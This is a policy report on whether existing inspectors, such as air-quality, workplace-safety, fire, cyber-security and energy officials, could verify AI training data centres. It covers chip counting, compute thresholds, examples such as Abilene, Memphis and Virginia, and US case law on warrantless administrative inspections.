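# Using existing site inspectors to check AI training and data-centre facilities

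## What there is to inspect at an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses large numbers of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models) and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running the model afterwards to answer users also takes accelerators, often the same ones. Public officials already have reasons to enter some of these buildings, including workplace safety, air pollution, fire, energy, cyber security and export control, but few of these reasons have much to do with what the chips compute. Governments have begun to write rules about AI models themselves, and they mostly rely on companies to tell them whether the rules apply. One way to check what the companies report would be to use the inspectors who already visit.

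### The building and the machines

From the air, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse with an unusual amount of machinery around it. In its *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI says it identifies these sites in satellite images by looking for cooling units beside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators (usually diesel), and an electrical substation.

The accelerators sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A common model from the chip maker Nvidia, the NVL72, holds 72 accelerators in a footprint of about half a square metre and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in other data centres commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries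 it outdoors to a cooling tower or a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator. During training the chips must also exchange data constantly, and dense cabling between the racks lets thousands of them work as one machine. The developer Crusoe designed the first two buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, to run up to 100,000 accelerators on a single network (Crusoe 2024).

Data centres get electricity from the grid, from on-site power plants, or from both. The on-site plants mostly burn natural gas. A plant's purpose can be less clear than its size. Epoch AI expected the Abilene campus to start on its own gas turbines and add grid power later. But Oracle, one of the companies there, has described the 350-megawatt plant as a backup, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The difference matters to an air-quality inspector because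 emissions depend on how many hours the turbines run.

A data centre's power is reported in two ways that are easy to confuse. IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment use. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI assumes that peak total facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 times for everyone else.

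### Owner, operator and tenant

The operator of a data centre runs the building. The tenant uses the computers in it and may be a different company. "Owner" is ambiguous because one firm can own the land, another the building and a third the chips.

*Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, distinguishes hyperscalers, which run vast facilities mainly for their own work, from colocation companies, which lease space to others. *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy*, by analysts at Creative Strategies, describes an arrangement in which the landlord provides only a building that can support the required density. The tenant can own the accelerators, design the network and keep control of the computing.

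Abilene involves more companies than that. Investment funds sponsored the first two buildings, and Crusoe agreed to design, build and operate them. Crusoe's announcement described the sole tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant"; Data Center Dynamics identified it as Oracle. Oracle owns the chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reports that Oracle operates the facilities as part of its cloud service. OpenAI uses the computing. Crusoe and Oracle could therefore each be called the operator, but the models at stake are OpenAI's. Next door, on the same tract, Crusoe is building two more buildings for Microsoft, with a separate 900-megawatt power plant.

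The company that admits an inspector may therefore know the site's cooling equipment in detail but nothing about the training done there. Public information does not always identify the company using the chips. In one copy of its database, Epoch AI recorded a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but an AI company using the chips for only 71, and some of those entries were guesses. A rule that applies to "the operator" without defining the term could fall to the company least able to provide the information required.

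### Four things a rule could ask about

Rules for an AI data centre could cover the building and its hazards, the number and location of the chips, the computing work the chips do, or the safety and security of the resulting models. Each requires different evidence, and a site visit helps much more with some than with others.

**The building and its hazards.** Inspectors of industrial sites are used to fuel tanks, exhaust stacks and high-voltage equipment, which are much the same in a data centre as in a steelworks. *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (Saxena, 2026) reports a congresswoman's account of an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that ran dozens of gas turbines for months without air permits. An official can establish such a breach by counting the turbines and checking the permits. The law has gaps even here, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) found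 no legally binding energy standards that apply explicitly to the operation of private data centres in the United States.

Inspectors can check **the number and location of the chips**. This matters most for export control, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and chips are easy to move. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips, and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. Undeclared chips are harder to find, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms.

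Counting also requires agreement on what to count. Crusoe (2025) announced that each of its eight Abilene buildings would run up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". Read literally, that means up to 50,000 racks of 72 accelerators each. Epoch AI finds that companies using such phrases usually mean individual accelerators, so an inspector who took the wording literally would overcount by a factor of 72. Where no company has disclosed a number, Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power and divides it by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server and the network. It expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough for a public database, but a regulator would want much greater accuracy before imposing a fine.

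**The computing work.** A rack training a new model looks much like a rack serving an old one. The rules in this area mostly apply to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports from developers above a training threshold and from cloud providers hosting clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking. A later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on figures the companies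 report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

A compute threshold applies to a model rather than a site, so if a developer spreads one training run over several data centres, an inspector at any one of them sees only part of the total. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and a verifier checks it. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a forbidden run.

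**The safety and security of the models.** A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored in a file that a company can copy to another building. An inspector can check the physical side of security by looking at the locks, the badges and the list of people with access to the servers. But a site visit reveals almost nothing about safety, such as whether a model would help a user make a weapon. Finding that out requires tests of the model itself, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the tester must also be sure of testing the model the company actually trains or deploys.

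### Inspection and its neighbours

An inspection is a visit by a public official, or someone acting for one, to check a site against a legal requirement. In political debate, people often call other kinds of checks inspections too.

Reporting means that the company sends figures to the authority. Two bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would require it. One would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts submit yearly environmental reports to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The other would make operators disclose their ownership, energy use and water use to the Energy Information Administration, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports, according to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power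 and water*. Fines for misleading reports deter operators only if someone can detect that the reports are misleading. Saxena mentions a data centre under construction in Vernon, California, whose developer has secured 49.5 megawatts of power, just under the first bill's threshold. This may be a coincidence, but an agency that had only company reports could not tell.

An audit is a systematic check of records and practices. Private firms often carry out audits, often without any legal power of entry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

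A model evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, and the tester does not need to visit the data centre. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release, by agreement with the developers and without a statutory mandate.

Routine inspections happen on a schedule, while for-cause inspections follow a specific concern, such as a complaint or an implausible report. Either kind can be unannounced.

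### An example site

Suppose, as an illustration, that a campus has 100 megawatts of IT power and 50,000 accelerators. A landlord runs it for a single AI developer, which leases the whole site and brings its own chips. Gas turbines stand behind the buildings. These proportions are realistic. They are roughly those of half the first phase at Abilene, where two buildings have 206 megawatts of IT power for up to 100,000 accelerators. At 72 accelerators per rack, the campus would fill just under 700 racks. It would need about 140 megawatts in total at peak, based on the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI applies to IT power at sites hyperscalers do not run.

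The example site is middling in size. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI covered in late 2026 averaged about 160 megawatts of IT power, and the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246. Some proposals would exclude the example site from inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, would limit any data-centre inspections to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets.

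Middling does not mean slow. Epoch AI puts the peak performance of the two Abilene buildings at about 5 × 10^20 operations per second, so the example site would have about 2.5 × 10^20. Assume that a training run achieves 40% of that peak:

- 0.4 × 2.5 × 10^20 = 10^20 operations per second
- 10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A training run at the example site could cross the EU's threshold in a little over a day. Training the most advanced models takes far longer. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would occupy the site for roughly two months.

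### Why use the inspectors who already exist

Existing agencies employ people who know how to inspect industrial sites and record what they find. Many of these inspectors have legal powers of entry, which a new body would have to obtain from a legislature. Their agencies also have local offices, which a new body would have to open or do without. The main doubt about using these inspectors is that their legal powers and training are for other work.

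This doubt raises practical questions at the example site. May an air-quality inspector who is there to check the turbines ask the tenant what it is using its chips for? Could the inspector tell whether the answer was true? Would anyone visit often enough to matter, when a run can cross a legal threshold in 28 hours? If the air agency, the fire service and the export-control office all want information about the same 700 racks, which of them should ask for it?

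## Who already inspects data centres

Cyber-security and energy supervisors get closer to the computing than most officials who enter data centres today, but even they do not ask what models the chips are training. The last column of the table lists the questions each official has no reason to ask in their present job.

| Who | Main law | What prompts a visit | What the official sees | Outside the job |
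|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace-safety inspectors, federal or state | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 or a state equivalent | Deaths, serious injuries, complaints, targeted programmes | Building work, electrical hazards, heat, injury records | What the servers compute |
| US state and county air inspectors, and the EPA | Clean Air Act, state law, the site's permit | Routine checks, complaints, reported malfunctions | Generators, turbines, fuel and running logs | Who uses the chips, and for what |
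| US fire and building officials | State and local codes | Stages of construction, opening, later fire checks | Wiring, exits, sprinklers, batteries, fuel tanks | Computing records and customers |
| US grid-reliability auditors | Federal Power Act, section 215 | Audit cycle, grid disturbances | Protection settings and control systems of registered companies | Which model is training |
| US Energy Information Administration | Federal energy-data laws | No visits, only surveys | Figures the company reports | Anything beyond energy use |
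| Health and Safety Executive or local council (Great Britain) | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Accidents, concerns, targeted checks | Building work and workplace hazards | What the servers compute |
| Environment Agency (England) | Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016 | Permit checks, incidents | Generators, fuel storage, emission records | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| National cyber-security authorities (EU) | NIS2 Directive, through national law | Planned or random checks, security incidents | Access controls, security policies, evidence of how they work | Whether a training run crosses a compute threshold |
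| Energy-conservation supervisors (China) | Energy Conservation Law | Annual government programmes | Meters, energy records, cooling efficiency | The purpose of the computing |

### Generators and the air permit

In the United States, state and local governments make most decisions about where a data centre can go. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) found no federal permit requirement that applies to every energy project serving data centres. Federal agencies get involved when a site has particular equipment. For example, the developer Fermi America has proposed nuclear reactors on a campus in Carson County, Texas, and these would fall under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

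The Clean Air Act applies to almost all large sites because of their generators and turbines. Section 114 gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its own right of entry, but state and county agencies do most of the permitting and inspecting. On 10 June 2026 the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the agency would not pursue national environmental requirements or recommendations for the AI industry. He said that states and communities should decide what suits each facility. Existing federal obligations stay in force, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* (2026).

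Virginia shows what this work involves at scale. Virginia Conservation Network's *Data Center Siting & Transparency* cites state records of air permits for more than 13,000 data-centre backup generators. One of those permits covers a data centre owned by Chirisa Richmond LLC in Chesterfield County. Virginia DEQ (2025), the state's Department of Environmental Quality, set out there exactly what its inspectors may do. They may:

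- enter the premises
- copy any records that the permit or the state's air regulations require
- inspect equipment and processes subject to the permit or those regulations
- take samples and run tests

Inspectors may come during business hours or whenever the facility is operating. Data centres operate all the time, so on an ordinary reading of this rule, inspectors could come at any hour.

Inside, the inspector would find detailed records of 46 diesel engines. Forty of them must each have an hour meter that cannot be reset, and the owner must read it every day the engine runs. The company must keep five years of records, including fuel use and the reason an engine ran. The permit doesn't require similar records for the servers. The generators total 132 megawatts, which gives a rough idea of the site's size, though data centres often install spare units. The permit requires a new owner to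 notify DEQ within 30 days of taking over, but it doesn't require this of a new tenant, so the AI developer could change without DEQ finding out.

A proposed data centre may not have a tenant when the agency starts work. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wrote in *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) that most data-centre proposals in his state were speculative and had no identified end user. By then, 58 projects had approached the state's environmental agency about permits, according to the governor's office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026). Fifteen had applied for at least one permit, and five had all the permits they needed for a first phase.

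An air agency can also penalise a data centre before it opens. Amazon was still building its Cosner Tech campus in Spotsylvania County, Virginia, when a power cut on 31 May 2025 started some of the diesel generators. Their pollution controls did not work properly, and the engines exceeded their hourly limit for nitrogen oxides. Amazon reported the failure to Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), as its permit required. The company's later tests also found smoke slightly denser than the permit allowed. DEQ fined Amazon $72,067.80, according to Fredericksburg Free Press' *DEQ issued air pollution violations on Spotsylvania data center campus in 2025* (2026).

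The system worked, but slowly and mostly on evidence from the company. DEQ issued its notice of violation almost five months after the power cut. It didn't produce an inspection report noting that the retested generators complied until May 2026, nearly a year after the failure. That pace may be acceptable for a faulty generator that the owner has already reported, but it would be too slow for a training run that can cross a legal threshold in 28 hours.

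DEQ's remit also limits what it examines about pollution. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, commissioned a study of the health effects of on-site power at a Vantage-owned data centre in Sterling. Virginia DEQ (2026) responded with a report on whether the site complied with air standards and what permit it needed. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that the two reports addressed different questions, because the agency had looked at compliance and the council at health. An agency that keeps this closely to its legal remit on generator exhaust is unlikely to start asking about model training on its own initiative.

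Virginia DEQ can do some of its checking without entering a site. Its *Data Center Air Monitoring Project* describes a first phase in which staff will move seven air sensors around Loudoun County. An EPA grant funds the project. The sensors can show that an area needs closer attention, but linking the pollution to one company's engine would usually require that engine's running log.

### What Virginia changed in 2026

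Virginia has been tightening its rules while developers hurry to apply under the old ones. Virginia DEQ expects much stronger pollution controls on data-centre diesel generators for permit applications from 1 July 2026. One developer requested permits for 280 generators in April, the day after the governor signed the new air-pollution law, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data Centers Raced to Beat Virginia's New Clean Air Law*. Another applied for one building a day before the deadline and missed it for the other three on the same campus. An inspector there will have to apply two standards to engines that may look identical.

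On 18 September 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Executive Order 22, which covers both data centres and AI risk. It gives DEQ 180 days, until mid-March 2027, to review the combined effects of backup generators across the state. The review will cover how many there are, where they are and whether owners could fit better controls. Spanberger also barred state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide material information about proposed data centres, such as their expected demand for resources, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Launches Data Center Accountability Framework* (2026). It is less clear whether the future tenant's name counts as material.

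The AI half of the order creates a task force to look at risks to jobs, privacy and cyber security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia's Data Center Boom* (2026). The state's energy office handles the work on data centres. The task force has different leaders, including the Chief Transformation Officer, according to the text quoted by lowkell (2026) in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"*. The order therefore covers both the buildings and the AI, but gives the people who visit the buildings no part in checking the AI. Spanberger followed it on 23 October with a directive on cyber threats from AI. Its title, as listed in the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions*, mentions "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI.

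### xAI's turbines in and near Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested the air agencies harder than any other developer. It says it built Colossus, its first Memphis data centre, in 122 days in 2024. The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

The Shelby County Health Department issues air permits in Memphis and had jurisdiction over the site. At first it considered the turbines temporary equipment, exempt from permits if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew over the site and counted 35. It then published a thermal image showing heat from 33 of them. The department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the data centre started operating.

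Campaigners in an aircraft, not a site inspector, made the count that drove the public dispute. The City of Memphis commissioned air tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but the law centre objected that the tests did not measure ozone.

The second site, Colossus 2, has its data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, but the turbines that power it are across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality regulates them. That agency also held that portable turbines could run for up to a year without a permit. Tennessee's air inspectors have no authority over the turbines, and the Mississippi inspectors who can check them have no reason to visit the computers.

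On 14 April 2026 the civil-rights organisation NAACP, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the environmental law group Earthjustice sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in a federal court in Mississippi. According to Crowell & Moring, the plaintiffs allege that the companies ran 57 portable turbines for Colossus 2 without the required air permits. They sued under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the Act, and asked for substantial penalties.

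On 16 June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it thrown out, arguing that the suit threatened the power supply of AI systems that support military operations. It also argued that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, so private citizens cannot bring such a suit over the government's objection. Crowell & Moring thought the court was unlikely to accept that theory but called its possible consequences extremely broad.

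On this record, the existing inspectors did not keep up. Detecting the gas turbines was easy, because they are large and hot and anyone with an aircraft could count them. But both agencies had put the turbines in a legal category that needed no permit. At the Chirisa site in Virginia, the permit requires the owner to log each engine's operation and open the logs to inspectors. A turbine outside the permit system has no such permit conditions to meet, so the agency has less to inspect just when a site is growing fastest. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to clarify which parts of a project a developer may build before it has a major air permit, as long as those parts emit nothing themselves. If the proposal is adopted, more of a data centre could be built before an air inspector has a permit to enforce.

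The constitutional argument in the Justice Department's intervention concerns private plaintiffs and would not stop a state inspector from doing their job. But the department's national-security argument would be at least as easy to make against an official who wanted to inspect AI chips.

### Workers, fire and the grid

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or an equivalent state agency, inspects data centres because they are workplaces. Employers must report a work-related death within eight hours, and an inspection usually follows. When a worker died in June 2025 at a data-centre campus under construction in Fayetteville, Georgia, the developer, QTS, said it was cooperating with OSHA.

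OSHA inspectors have an advantage over air inspectors because they can interview workers in private and pursue several companies over one hazard. The agency may cite a technology company that created a hazard or exposed workers to it, even if a general contractor ran the building site, according to Fisher Phillips' *Workplace Safety Guide for Developing and Operating Data Centers* (2026). At a campus like Abilene, where the landlord, operator and AI developer are separate, an OSHA inspector could have good reason to work out who directs whom. The inspector could also ask a technician whether a rack was live during a repair. The technician might know what the rack was computing too, but that is irrelevant to the hazard.

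Fire and building officials probably see more of a data centre than any other public employees. They check wiring, exits and sprinklers before the building opens, and fire officials may come back to look at batteries and fuel. The server halls have sprinklers and exits too, so these officials walk among the racks. Builders also file electrical drawings with them, which can show how much power each hall should receive. The officials could notice if a hall described as storage were full of liquid-cooled machines. But the codes they enforce give them no reason to open a server or ask for a customer's computing records.

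The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a non-profit body under federal oversight, and its regional partners audit the reliability practices of the high-voltage grid's owners and operators. A data centre that only buys electricity has generally been outside that system, though a large power plant on the site can bring the plant's owner into it. An order in Virginia requires the state energy department to study how data centres could stay connected to the grid during brief voltage disturbances.

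The Energy Information Administration collects statistics and does not send inspectors. It surveyed 50 data centres for a pilot study published in 2021 and got nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The same report describes ENERGY STAR, a voluntary federal label that nearly 300 data centres have earned. Its rating method effectively removes the electricity used by the computers, which is the part that would interest an AI regulator, and rates the rest of the building.

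States may get better figures because they want to tax the electricity. Since 1 July 2026 Virginia has charged data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia's Data Center Boom*. If the example site drew its peak of 140 megawatts all year, it would owe about $13.5 million before any refund under the tax's statewide cap, which gives the state a strong reason to check the meter. Pennsylvania's new terms for large data centres include annual reports on energy and water use to the environmental and revenue departments. They also give the environmental agency audit rights, with automatic penalties for non-compliance, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers*.

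### Britain and the European Union

British safety and environmental inspectors do much the same work as their American counterparts. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, safety inspectors can enter workplaces, take measurements and require people to answer questions. In England, a data centre needs an environmental permit if its generators could together burn fuel at a rate of more than 50 megawatts of heat, even if they rarely run. The example site would need one, because diesel generators able to carry its full 140 megawatts would burn fuel at a rate of roughly 350 megawatts of heat if they turned 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

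The larger change in Britain concerns cyber security. The government named data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024, but that status alone did not give inspectors a right to enter. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would give them that right. As introduced, it covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of IT power, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them alongside the technology ministry. Cyber rules already let a regulator inspect a company, appoint someone else to do it or make the company hire an approved inspector, and the bill would extend that system to data centres. Much of the bill needs further regulations before it can take effect.

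The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers companies that provide data-centre services. National authorities can inspect the larger ones on site, including through random checks, and demand documents and evidence that security measures work. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law, and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to it.

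Two features of NIS2 limit its usefulness for AI. First, its definition of data-centre services excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, which could include an AI developer's own training site. The developer might still fall under the directive for another reason, such as selling cloud services. The British bill does include in-house sites, if they are above 10 megawatts. Second, NIS2 makes the country where a company has its main EU establishment responsible for supervision. If a firm based in Ireland runs a data centre in Finland, the Irish authority is in charge and may need Finnish help to inspect the building.

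Under EU energy rules, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their electricity and water use each year, including the electricity that goes to IT equipment. They must also report a measure of server capacity. Companies supply these figures to a European database, and the duty to report does not itself involve anyone inspecting the machines.

### China's energy supervisors

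China sends officials to check data-centre energy use. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets annual programmes for supervising industrial energy conservation, and several recent programmes have included data centres. Provincial and local supervisors carry out the checks, either by reviewing documents or by visiting the site.

Chinese officials check a data centre's power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. A national standard published in 2021 caps this ratio at 1.5. The example site's ratio is 1.4 at peak, so it would pass if its annual figure were similar. To check the ratio, officials need a separate, credible reading for the IT equipment, which is the number that ENERGY STAR takes out. They therefore have a routine reason to examine the meters for that equipment. However, they are looking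 for wasteful cooling, and a site that used all its power on a forbidden training run could have a very good ratio.

### How close each agency comes to the chips

Air and workplace-safety inspectors have the least to do with the computing. They have practical powers and long experience of industrial sites, but they could do their jobs properly at an AI data centre without learning what an accelerator is. Fire and building officials walk past the racks, but they are mainly concerned with the racks' weight on the floor and the heat they produce.

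The work of energy supervisors and tax officials is more useful here, because computing takes electricity. A trustworthy meter reading can put an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. But an annual total is far too coarse to check a compute threshold. A 28-hour run at the example site takes up about 0.3% of the year, and the total would look the same if the chips had spent those hours answering users.

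Of the domestic inspectors, cyber-security authorities come closest to the computing itself. They have reason to ask who can access the servers and to see logs of who did, which could help protect a model's weights from theft. Export-control officers focus on where the chips are and who has them. None of these officials is currently responsible for asking an AI developer how many operations its last training run used, or for checking the answer.

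## What a right of entry allows an inspector to examine

A right of entry lets an inspector onto a site, but what the inspector may then look at, copy, test or ask about depends on why the law allows the entry. An official who enters an AI data centre to check the wiring, for example, has no general right to search it.

In Michigan v. Clifford, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984, fire investigators had entered a burned house in Detroit without a warrant, found the cause of the fire in the basement and gone on to search upstairs. Four justices wrote that even a lawful search for the cause would not have justified going upstairs. Once the investigators knew how the fire had started, they could only have been looking for evidence of arson, and for that they needed a criminal warrant.

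### How US law treats inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In a criminal case, the police normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court has applied the amendment to regulatory inspections for more than fifty years. Judge Hartz (2024) set out that history in *Johnson v. Smith*, writing for the federal appeals court that covers Kansas.

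In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), the US Supreme Court sided with Roland Camara, whom San Francisco had prosecuted for repeatedly refusing to admit housing inspectors who had no warrant. An inspector on a routine annual visit had learned that Camara was living in part of a building where the permit did not allow it. The Court reasoned that a person facing an inspector without a warrant cannot tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far it may go, or whether the inspector has any authority.

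But the Court required less of inspectors than of police. An inspector does not need to suspect anyone to get a warrant. A judge may issue an administrative warrant if the agency has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect and the building meets them. The standards can rest on the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area. In a companion case, See v. City of Seattle, the Court applied the same rule to a commercial warehouse whose owner had turned away a fire inspector.

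The Court soon allowed exceptions to the warrant requirement. In Colonnade Catering v. United States (1970), a caterer refused to unlock a liquor storeroom and federal agents broke the lock. The Court held that Congress could authorise inspections of liquor dealers without a warrant, because officials had inspected the trade since before the Constitution. The agents were still wrong to break in, because the statute made refusal an offence but did not authorise forced entry. United States v. Biswell (1972) extended the exception to a pawnshop that dealt in guns. Gun regulation had a shorter history, but dealers accepted a federal licence knowing that inspections came with it. The Court also thought surprise essential, because guns can be hidden more quickly than defects in a building.

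In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business. He had no warrant and no complaint to follow up, and the manager refused. The Court backed the manager, because labour rules that cover nearly every business do not make any one industry closely regulated enough to be inspected without a warrant. It rejected the government's argument that employers would fix or hide hazards while the inspector fetched a warrant, because an inspector can get one in advance without telling the employer, and the Court expected most employers to consent anyway. A data centre can therefore turn away an OSHA inspector who has no warrant, and the inspector must then go to a judge for one.

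In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), the Supreme Court upheld warrantless inspections of mines. The federal mine-safety law set safety standards and required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines. If an owner refused to admit an inspector, the inspector had to go to court rather than force entry. The company in the case ran stone quarries and objected that federal rules had covered quarries only since 1966. The Court answered that if the length of regulation were the only test, no new industry, however dangerous, could ever be inspected without a warrant. It gave nuclear power as an example, and the argument for inspecting AI data centres without a warrant relies heavily on that example.

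The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They copied down identification numbers, checked them on a police computer and found that some of the vehicles were stolen. The Court upheld the search. Officials may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant if three conditions hold:

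- the government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to further the scheme
- the statute does the work of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen, defining their scope and limiting the inspectors' discretion

The Court added that an otherwise proper inspection does not become unlawful because it turns up evidence of other crimes. New York required vehicle dismantlers to register, pay a fee, display their registration, keep a record book and admit inspectors. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that few businesses would escape the warrant exception if these rules were enough to trigger it, since the city regulated bowling alleys, laundries and coffeehouses in similar or stricter ways. Five years later, in People v. Scott, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution. A state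 inspector may therefore need a warrant where a federal inspector would not.

### Recent limits on warrantless inspection

Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show them on demand by five votes to four, because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the officer's request before it faced a penalty, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It did not add hotels, because many other businesses were also subject to licences, taxes and sanitary rules.

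The ruling left inspectors with several options. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) did not question the duty to keep the records, and police could still see them with the hotel's consent or an administrative warrant. National Law Review noted that an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without probable cause, would also be enough. It said the decision might matter less in national-security settings, where other exceptions to the warrant requirement can apply.

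The Kansas case concerned a kennel on Scott Johnson's homestead, where he trains bird dogs. State inspectors could make routine inspections unannounced, and he could lose his licence if he refused them. Hartz wrote that a court should consider four things in deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: its history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive its rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and whether the industry would threaten the public if left unregulated. The appeals court sent the case back for evidence on these points.

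Johnson and his wife won at trial. Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the kennel rules were detailed, which helped the state, but that Kansas had regulated boarding kennels for only 34 years, only nine states had similar inspections, and looking after dogs is not inherently dangerous (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, on animallaw.info). She permanently barred Kansas from carrying out surprise routine inspections of these kennels without a warrant and from making a licence conditional on consent to them. Inspectors may still come with a warrant, after a complaint, or with the owner's voluntary consent. The state agriculture department said it was abiding by the injunction, according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*.

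A New York trial court also ruled against unannounced, warrantless inspections of cannabis businesses in Super Smoke N' Save v. New York State Cannabis Control Board. In *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, Woislaw (2025) explains that the state's rules put too few limits on inspectors' discretion. Woislaw is not neutral, since he also filed a brief supporting the kennel owners for the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group. But he accepts that selling an intoxicating product may be dangerous enough to justify an exception to the warrant requirement, and he attributes New York's loss to how it wrote the rules.

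In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison in Texas refused immigration officers an administrative warrant to search locked rooms at a business, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. The officers wanted to find people without lawful immigration status, partly to investigate whether the employer was hiring them illegally. Because employers can face criminal penalties for such hiring, Edison considered the search "inherently criminal" and said the officers needed a criminal warrant. He also found the request far too broad. He refused a second, similar application in June.

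Edison's ruling does not bind other courts, and it is in tension with Burger, which allowed one inspection to serve both regulatory and criminal aims. Still, a company could cite Edison to oppose an administrative warrant to look for smuggled AI chips, because smuggling them is a crime under US export law.

### Could AI data centres be a closely regulated industry?

AI data centres are almost certainly not a closely regulated industry today. The example site must follow rules on workplace safety, generators, fire and perhaps electricity tax. Factories and hospitals follow much the same rules, and the US Supreme Court rejected arguments based on rules of that kind in both Barlow's and Patel.

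A future statute would have a better chance. Its supporters could argue as follows:

1. A new industry can be closely regulated without a long history if it poses a serious danger, as the Court said of nuclear power.
2. AI data centres are new, and some of the models trained in them could be very dangerous.
3. A legislature can give these sites detailed rules that ordinary businesses do not have.
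4. Evidence of a forbidden training run could disappear while an inspector waits for a warrant.

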